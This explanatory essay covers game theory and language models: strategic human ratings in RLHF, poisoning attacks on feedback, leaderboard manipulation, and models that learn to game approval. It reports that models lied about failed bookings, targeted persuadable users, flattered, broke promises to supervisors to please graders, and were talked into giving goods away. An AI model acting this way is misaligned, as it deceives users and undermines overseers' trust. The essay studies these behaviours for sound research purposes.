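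A good average guess also does not guarantee a win. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) entered 20 models in guessing games against recorded human players over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, each winning 17 per cent of its games. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 per cent. How good these figures are depends on the number of players, since ten equally good players would each be expected to win 10 per cent of the time. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4.1, one of the two best, came out in 2025 and does no extended reasoning.

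One reason may be that models underestimate how much people vary. Huang and colleagues compared the spread of predicted and real human behaviour on nine tasks, and the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the real spread. A model that predicts the typical player well can still misjudge a particular group, especially after a few rounds, when its members' behaviour has diverged.

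Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that people play the textbook solution plus a systematic error caused by limited thinking, while language models retrieve the textbook solution from their training data. This explanation fits the zeros in Kim's experiment but fits the Prisoner's Dilemma poorly. The textbook solution in a single round is to defect, yet one study Teo lists found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Training models to be agreeable may affect their play at least as much as the textbook solutions they have learned.

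### A shop that customers could talk down

Agreeableness cost Claude Sonnet 3.7 money when it ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model, under the name Claudius, choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers over Slack. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

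The customers were playing a best response, because they lost nothing by asking for a discount, could ask again if refused, and Claudius had no effective way to penalize them for persisting. When an employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

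In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic gave little of the credit to the chief executive, Seymour Cash. When Claudius asked it to approve lenient treatment for a customer, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity continued in another form. The fixed checking procedures were more useful, probably because customers can talk a manager into an exception more easily than they can get a required step skipped.

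Customers outside Anthropic were harder on the system. In late 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* installed a version of the shop in its newsroom and invited its journalists to test it. They talked Claudius into setting every price to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation 5. After Andon Labs installed a newer model and the AI chief executive, a journalist used forged documents to claim that the board had suspended the chief executive's authority. The two agents accepted the documents after discussing them, and prices went back to zero. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

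## Can people manipulate a language model through the feedback that trains it?

The customers who talked Claudius into giving them free goods affected one shop. Ratings can affect many more people, because developers use them to train the models that all users get later. A user who knows this may rate an answer to influence the next model rather than to judge the answer's quality.

### How a rating becomes a reward

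In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers usually assume that a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r measures how much the rater values each answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model. If A is worth 1 more than B, the rater chooses it 73 per cent of the time. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the choices people actually made become as likely as possible, and trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

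Ordinary users also provide feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT lets people rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, and say whether a regenerated answer is better than the first. OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers with other comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

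### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters decide how cautious a model should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If they report honestly and the developer averages their reports, the setting is 0.5. The third rater wants more caution and can raise the setting to 0.53 by reporting 1.0.

If the developer uses the median, or middle report, the setting is 0.4 whether the third rater reports 0.9 or 1.0. A report below 0.4 would lower the setting, but this rater wants it higher. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

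Under averaging, the other raters can exaggerate too. The first does best to report 0, the third to report 1, and the second to report 0.2, which brings the average to 0.4. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, which leaves the third rater worse off than if everyone had been honest. They also mislead the developer, because two of the three raters appear to hold extreme views.

The median can leave raters less satisfied overall than the average of their honest ratings would, because it ignores how far the other raters are from the middle one. If each rater's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the setting and what they want, the total is 0.29 at the median and 0.26 at the honest average.

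### What strategyproof training costs

Raters care about many features of a language model, which makes the problem harder. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who each want the final model to suit their own preferences. They prove that two existing methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof.

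One of these methods aims for the highest total payoff. In the paper's example, with labels added here, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both. Answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| | First rater's payoff | Second rater's payoff | True total | Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
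| **Answer B** | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

If the raters report honestly, the method chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method chooses B. The first rater gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single strategic rater disagrees with all the others and falsely claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values. The resulting model is worth almost nothing to the raters on average, although a nearly ideal one was available. This worst case doesn't show how much harm a typical strategic rater would do.

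Requiring strict strategyproofness can greatly reduce the total payoff. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, a method that always follows one does badly when the other nine want the opposite. More data cannot help, because the limit applies even when the method knows every rater's reported preferences perfectly.

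Their remedy leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It first uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature, along with a range of plausible errors. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, many sets of medians are possible, and the method picks the model whose worst score across those sets is highest.

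If there are d features and each rater makes n comparisons, a rater can gain at most about

κ√(d/n)

by misreporting, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is larger when the rater's comparisons give less information about the range of models that training could produce. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve this bound.

The loss in quality is at most about √(d/k) + kκ*√(d/n), where κ* measures the same kind of gap for the best model only. The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and the second from estimation errors. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second. To keep the second term from growing, each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons.

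The guarantee holds only if raters' payoffs are weighted sums of known features, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Under that last condition, choosing a model becomes a series of separate settings like the one for caution. Real features often conflict; for example, a shorter answer usually leaves out detail. In the example above, the only choices are A and B, so more brevity means less warmth and the guarantee doesn't apply.

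The median also has to be close to the average. This is plausible if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares about something much more than everyone else does. Finally, the raters have to represent the people the model will serve. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, more than three quarters were under 35 and 63 per cent were men, though this partly reflects where the researchers recruited them.

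*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a similar compromise for groups of raters. Each group's payoff is the probability that the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under the paper's method, a group does best by naming its true favourite and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its preferences.

### When ordinary training works like a vote

A newer result is more favorable to standard RLHF, which usually pools all the comparisons without recording who made them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting model gives each person, on average, the same payoff as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks a rater at random and gives the answer that rater chose.

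Suppose seven of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. The lottery then picks A 70 per cent of the time. Each rater controls a tenth of the probability, so voting against their own preference would only make the answer they like less more likely. As raters' choices become free of noise, RLHF therefore approaches a strategyproof voting rule.

Raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when their choices are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who only slightly prefers A might choose it 60 per cent of the time. Always choosing A instead would raise A's probability in the lottery by 4 percentage points. This is only mildly dishonest, but it makes a weak preference look like a strong one.

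The two papers study different methods. The method that the first rater manipulated in the brevity example estimates how strongly people feel and maximises the total, so raters can gain by exaggerating. Pooled RLHF without noise only counts votes, so raters have no way to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the mix of questions in training matches the mix the model will face in use. Their result requires the model to give each answer with the probability that its fitted scores imply, so it doesn't cover a model that developers train further to always give the top-scoring answer.

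Counting votes can also lower the total payoff. If a large majority slightly prefers one answer and a small group strongly prefers the other, following a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total payoff. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and the loss was limited. However, in the language-model set, which had 2,387 raters, some people would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

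### Charging raters for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when groups each submit a reward model, a group can usually gain by misreporting if there are no payments. The main exception is a group that values every output equally. Payments can make honesty worthwhile while still achieving the highest total value across the groups.

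A standard scheme, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, charges each rater for the loss their report causes the others. In the brevity example, an honest first rater pays nothing, because the second rater would have chosen A anyway, and keeps a payoff of ½. If the first rater lies and gets B, the second rater loses ½, so the first pays ½, keeps only ¼ and no longer gains by lying.

This works only if the developer can collect the charges and if money can compensate raters for a model they dislike. A company could deduct the charges from the fees it pays professional raters, but it would struggle to charge members of the public for giving a thumbs-down. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for this reason and designed their method to work without them.

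### People who know they are training an AI

The theory assumes that raters care about the later model and act on that concern. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this assumption in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the Ultimatum Game from the last section. Participants accepted or rejected offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some from an AI and some from another person.

In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, while 103 others were told nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). A second experiment added a group who were told that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were told nothing about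 training.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. The researchers paid out 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might act differently if honesty or fairness cost them more. Participants training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched and more inclined to insist on fairness.

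Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this to five experiments and found the same shift. It persisted when participants played again after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

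Another variation casts doubt on whether people were acting strategically. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports that the results were very similar when participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI. Kool told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

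*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) later tested this more directly. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, in some cases their own. Accepting low offers would have maximised their earnings, because it paid more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers too. Participants still tended to reject them.

These experiments are good evidence that people behave differently when they know they are training an AI, but weak evidence that they plan like the raters in the theory. The difference matters for the remedies because a strategyproof method works by removing the reward for misreporting, so it can't correct a change in behaviour that didn't depend on a reward.

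People can also deliberately steer what a model learns. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users taught it to write racist, sexist and antisemitic posts, and it was offline within 16 hours.

### What a few hundred hostile ratings can do

Tay learned from conversations as they happened, whereas developers of current models train on ratings in batches. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could still influence a model trained this way. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's own answers. They trained small open models of about 7 billion parameters on a mixture of hostile and honest ratings.

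After training on 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them hostile, the main model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in 51 to 65 per cent of multiple-choice tests, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 per cent. In similar tests with false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the attack. Because the changes were in the model itself, they would have affected every user.

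The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same mixture of ratings, it mostly answered truthfully about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 per cent of its open-ended answers contained the false claim. The exception was computer code, where the model used an insecure shortcut in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions, perhaps because it only had to favour an existing habit rather than learn a new fact.

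The effects look much smaller with direct preference optimization, a second common training method, at about 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent in open-ended answers, although the paper describes them as comparable. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use, and they warned major providers about the problem. Their study shows that ratings can change what a model asserts as well as its tone, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

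### Votes that rank the models

People also compare answers on public leaderboards, such as LMArena, where a visitor enters a prompt and votes for one of two anonymous models. The site combines the votes into a ranking, which can influence customers and investors. A model's developer therefore has a reason to manipulate the votes even if nobody uses them for training.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Single methods raised some models by as many as 15 to 20 places, and a combination of two methods raised one model by 45. Raising a model by two or three places often took less than 2 per cent of the votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, because a small change in score took them past several others. Hiding the models'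 names gave less protection than the site's designers assumed.

The researchers did not test any of this on a live ranking. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. Two per cent of 5 million would be 100,000 votes, which is a lot for one person but not necessarily for an organised group or a program that gets past the site's checks.

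These leaderboards use the same Bradley-Terry model as RLHF. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on pairwise comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking candidates insincerely. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documented effective strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the rule in some elections. The problem seems to have been smaller in Nauru, where lower places on the ballot count for much less.

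The researchers adapted Nauru's rule to leaderboards and tested it against manipulation by choosing which models are listed. It cut the largest possible rise in a model's rank from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for voters who always favour one model, and giving different groups of prompts equal weight.

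### Do honest ratings drown out the rest?

The common claim that one person's ratings hardly matter among millions is partly true of a leaderboard. Nearly every honest vote affects the same ranking, so a manipulator needs more votes as the total grows.

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice tests. The attack's success depended much more on the number of hostile ratings than on their share of the total. The researchers suggest that hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other matters and so don't counteract them.

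A small share of all ratings can be a large share of the ratings on one subject. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, but only 50 of them concern a particular small company. Someone who submits another 100 about that company contributes about 0.01 per cent of the data but two thirds of the ratings on the company. Honest ratings therefore protect widely discussed subjects better than obscure ones. Using a median or a vote doesn't fix this, because hostile raters can outnumber everyone else on a question that few people have rated.

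Filtering ratings can help limit manipulation. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter and weight ratings from unvetted users, based on differences in performance between models. For example, a user who often prefers the answers of a clearly weaker model is probably careless or dishonest, so the developer can give that user's ratings less weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another approach by Hao and Duan that learns over time which raters are most accurate and adjusts their influence accordingly.

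Such filters should catch careless raters more easily than strategic ones. A person who wants to change the model's answers about one company can rate everything else honestly and earn a good record. To catch this person, the developer would have to look for unusual groups of ratings on a single subject, but some of those will come from people who know the subject well and are correcting a real mistake.

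Strategyproof training doesn't solve this problem either, because it encourages raters to report their preferences honestly, and someone who wants the model to repeat a false story can honestly rate that story highly. Developers therefore have to check the answers to factual questions even when the ratings are honest.

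## Can a language model learn to game its users' approval?

In the last section, people chose their ratings to influence a model, but a model can also influence how people rate it. Developers who train a model to earn high ratings reward whatever makes people rate an answer highly, even if it is unrelated to the answer's quality.

Users want good answers, but training favours answers that users approve of. Let q be how good an answer is for the user, and m how much the user overrates it. Training then favours the answer with the highest q + m. If users overrate every answer equally, this is also the best answer. The two goals conflict only when users overrate some answers more than others.

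Suppose, with invented numbers, that a travel assistant tries to book a flight and fails. Admitting this is worth 2 to the user, who rates it 2. Claiming the flight is booked is worth −5, because the user will arrive at the airport without a ticket. But the user can't see that the booking failed and rates the reply 8, so training on ratings rewards the lie. A strategic user could wait for the ticket before rating the reply, but apps usually ask for a rating straight away.

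Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, is a milder result of the same incentive.

### A few persuadable users

Even if nearly all users judge well, a model can raise its average approval by manipulating the few who don't, provided it can tell which users they are. Suppose a manipulative reply gains *a* in approval from each of the 2 per cent of users who are persuadable and loses *b* with each of the others. Using it on everyone changes average approval by 0.02*a* − 0.98*b*, which is positive only if *a* is more than 49 times *b*. Using it only on the persuadable users raises average approval by 0.02*a*, however small *a* is.

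Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn through training to game its users' approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both before the next round.

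| Setting | What simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking assistant whose tool fails | Replies that don't mention the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Conversations in which they made the risky choice and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
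| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. One trained model encouraged a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell the pharmacy's medication and replace it after winning. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In those tests, every user was persuadable. The researchers then varied the proportion of persuadable users in the therapy setting, where each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. Persuadable users' profiles mentioned traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily. When only 2 per cent of users were persuadable, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

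The cue did not have to be related to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the users' profiles. The model learned to manipulate users who liked red but not those who liked blue.

When both kinds of user began with identical messages and had no profiles, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with persuadable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. With equal numbers of each, such a policy raises approval if a is more than about 0.27 times b. If only 2 per cent of users were persuadable, a would have to be more than about 13 times b, because most of the manipulated users would be people who dislike it. Targeting a small minority therefore depends on a clear cue to who is persuadable, which a service that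 remembers its users may well have.

Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model can exploit only weaknesses that raters have on average.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. The tests were also poor at detecting the original problem, since a model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were persuadable scored about the same as the model before training.

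The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the filter's four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter could stop the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users didn't mind, and the filter often missed this behaviour, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

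In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter that evaluates one conversation at a time can miss the combined effect of many slightly bad examples on a model.

### What simulated users cannot show

This was an early result with small models, and the researchers chose how the persuadable users would react. They accept that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that users go on to enjoy. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a weakness in users' judgement if there is one. They don't measure how many real people have such a weakness, or how large a and b are in practice.

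The simulation also ended with the conversation. A real traveller would later discover the missing ticket, complain and perhaps stop using the service. Later complaints would reduce the gain from lying if the developer counted them in training, but not if it trained only on ratings given at the time.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users because of cost and ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which real people rated a model's answers. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. This supports the idea that a model can learn to game real people's approval, but not that it learns to target a vulnerable minority.

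### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

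The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

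The problem is easy to miss before release because a model that has learned to win approval will look better in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI's new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

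### Judges that like flattery more than people do

Developers often replace human raters with models, which have their own weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery, length or vagueness. Three commercial models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models trained on human choices favoured flattery about as often as people did, but favoured jargon and vague answers much more often.

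The figure for people may understate the appeal of flattery. The researchers generated the opinions in the questions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the people judging the answers were reading praise for somebody else's view. Users may like praise for their own opinions more.

Using a model instead of users to judge answers doesn't remove the incentive to flatter and may strengthen it. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' errors by training them on extra pairs of answers in which the exaggerated one was marked as worse. Across the five features they studied, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

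### Strategy or habit?

A model may flatter users because it expects approval, or only because training reinforced flattery. Both count as strategies in game theory's broad sense, but the two kinds of model would behave differently when circumstances change.

| New situation | A model with a habit of flattery | A model that seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that raters now reward blunt criticism | Keeps flattering until further training | Becomes blunt immediately |
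| It meets a user who enjoys being contradicted, a type absent from its training | Agrees as usual | Contradicts the user |
| It becomes convinced that nobody will rate the answer | Keeps flattering | Has less reason to flatter |

The experiments of Williams and colleagues don't settle the question. Targeting looks strategic, but a habit triggered by words in a profile would produce it too, and the result with favourite colours shows how arbitrary the trigger can be. The model also learned to discourage bookings instead of lying about them, but selection could explain that, since the filter had been removing lies from its training data.

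The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often wrote plans to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated harmful motives openly. The model had not used such reasoning during training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer, so this is weak evidence either way.

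*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the first test in the table. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training, not a user.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The conflict between the two sides was also important, because in earlier trials that described only one side's preferences,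 models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that graders reward finishing | Broke it when told that graders reward honesty | Difference |
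|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that graders reward finishing the task. It broke its promise far less often after reading that graders reward honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have disappeared so easily.

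Later versions might just have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less during training. This is good evidence that training had made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

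The test may be less reliable for flattery. The researchers checked it on models they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had worked least well, rather than to the test. Either way, the study doesn't show that sycophantic chatbots seek users' approval in the way that o3 came to seek its grader's.

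vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

### When training favours the general strategy

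Whether training produces habits or reward-seeking may depend on how varied the training tasks are. In a simplified, invented example, a tendency's influence on a model grows by 1 per cent each time training rewards it. Each kind of task has its own useful habit, which starts with an influence of 1. Reward-seeking works on every kind of task but starts at 0.001. The model trains on 1,000 tasks, divided equally among the kinds.

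| Kinds of task | Final influence of each habit | Final influence of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 21 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 21 |

With two kinds of task, training rewards each habit 500 times, and the habits remain stronger than reward-seeking. With 100 kinds, it rewards each habit only ten times, and reward-seeking becomes stronger than any of them.

*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at first. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. If real training works this way, a developer who adds more kinds of task to discourage narrow habits may encourage reward-seeking instead.

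Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Most arguments about what training favours are still qualitative, and such measurements could help researchers compare and test them.

Habit and strategy may also coexist in one model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing a model by the computations that particular contexts activate and that selection strengthens or weakens. On this view, a model could flatter from habit in casual conversation but think about its grader when writing code. Researchers would then have to repeat the tests in the table in each context.

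The answer affects how well further training can reduce flattery. If flattery is a habit, penalising it should weaken it, at least in similar situations. But a model that flatters to gain approval might learn only that certain raters dislike flattery, and keep flattering anyone it predicts will like it.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Models are sometimes sycophantic because a user insists. A model that never changed its answer would resist this pressure, but it would also ignore users who are right. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure that the answer is A rather than B, and a user says B. If the user is right nine times out of ten, the odds shift from 4 to 1 in favour of A to 9 to 4 in favour of B, and the model should switch. If the user is only guessing, the odds should stay the same.

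In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built a test on this principle by specifying in the prompt how reliable the user is. A model with 7 billion parameters changed its answer 77 per cent of the time under pressure that carried no information, although changes in the user's style or prestige had no effect. It also changed its answer 98 per cent of the time when real evidence reversed. Even when the prompt described the user's claims as random, the model changed its answer 54 per cent of the time when the user contradicted it.

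Their remedy runs the model twice. The first run uses the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in. The researchers record the model's internal activity at the late layers, where it settles on an answer, then impose that activity on a second run with the original prompt. With this method, the model resisted pressure and followed evidence in essentially all of 300 test cases. A model trained only to resist pressure followed evidence about 1 per cent of the time.

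Yang and Yeung present the two-run method as an upper bound, not a ready-to-use tool. A single-run version resisted pressure 73 per cent of the time and followed evidence 97 per cent of the time. They tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Someone also has to write a version of the prompt without the pressure, which is difficult when a single sentence contains both pressure and evidence. The method doesn't help when users apply no pressure. For example, an assistant can earn a thumbs-up from a traveller who politely asks for a flight by falsely claiming that the booking went through.

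## What changes when the person and the system want the same thing?

A chatbot that wins approval by lying about a failed booking is pursuing a different goal from its user. Suppose developers could remove that difference by giving the system the same payoff as the user. The system would then gain nothing by flattering or deceiving the user, and the user would gain nothing by cheating the system. But the user would still have a reason to act strategically, because the system has to infer what the user wants from what the user does. For example, someone might click "like" on a song mainly to help a recommender learn their taste.

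### One reward, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows θ, which describes what they want, while the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. Each sees the other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on those actions, the state of the world and θ. The robot doesn't take on the human's desires, so if it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee rather than want coffee itself.

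Neither player needs a separate reward for teaching or learning, since both earn more once the system is better informed. It also matters less who leads. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when payoffs are identical, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads. Reaching it is hard because the two players have to interpret each other's actions in the same way, and a designer can program only one of them.

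### An action that pays less but teaches more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user makes two items. The system sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the user slightly prefers staples. A user who ignored the system would make two staples. A system that expects this behaviour infers from the two staples that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼, and makes 90 staples. If the user instead makes one of each, the system infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

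| User makes | Reward from the user's items | System makes | Reward from the system's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

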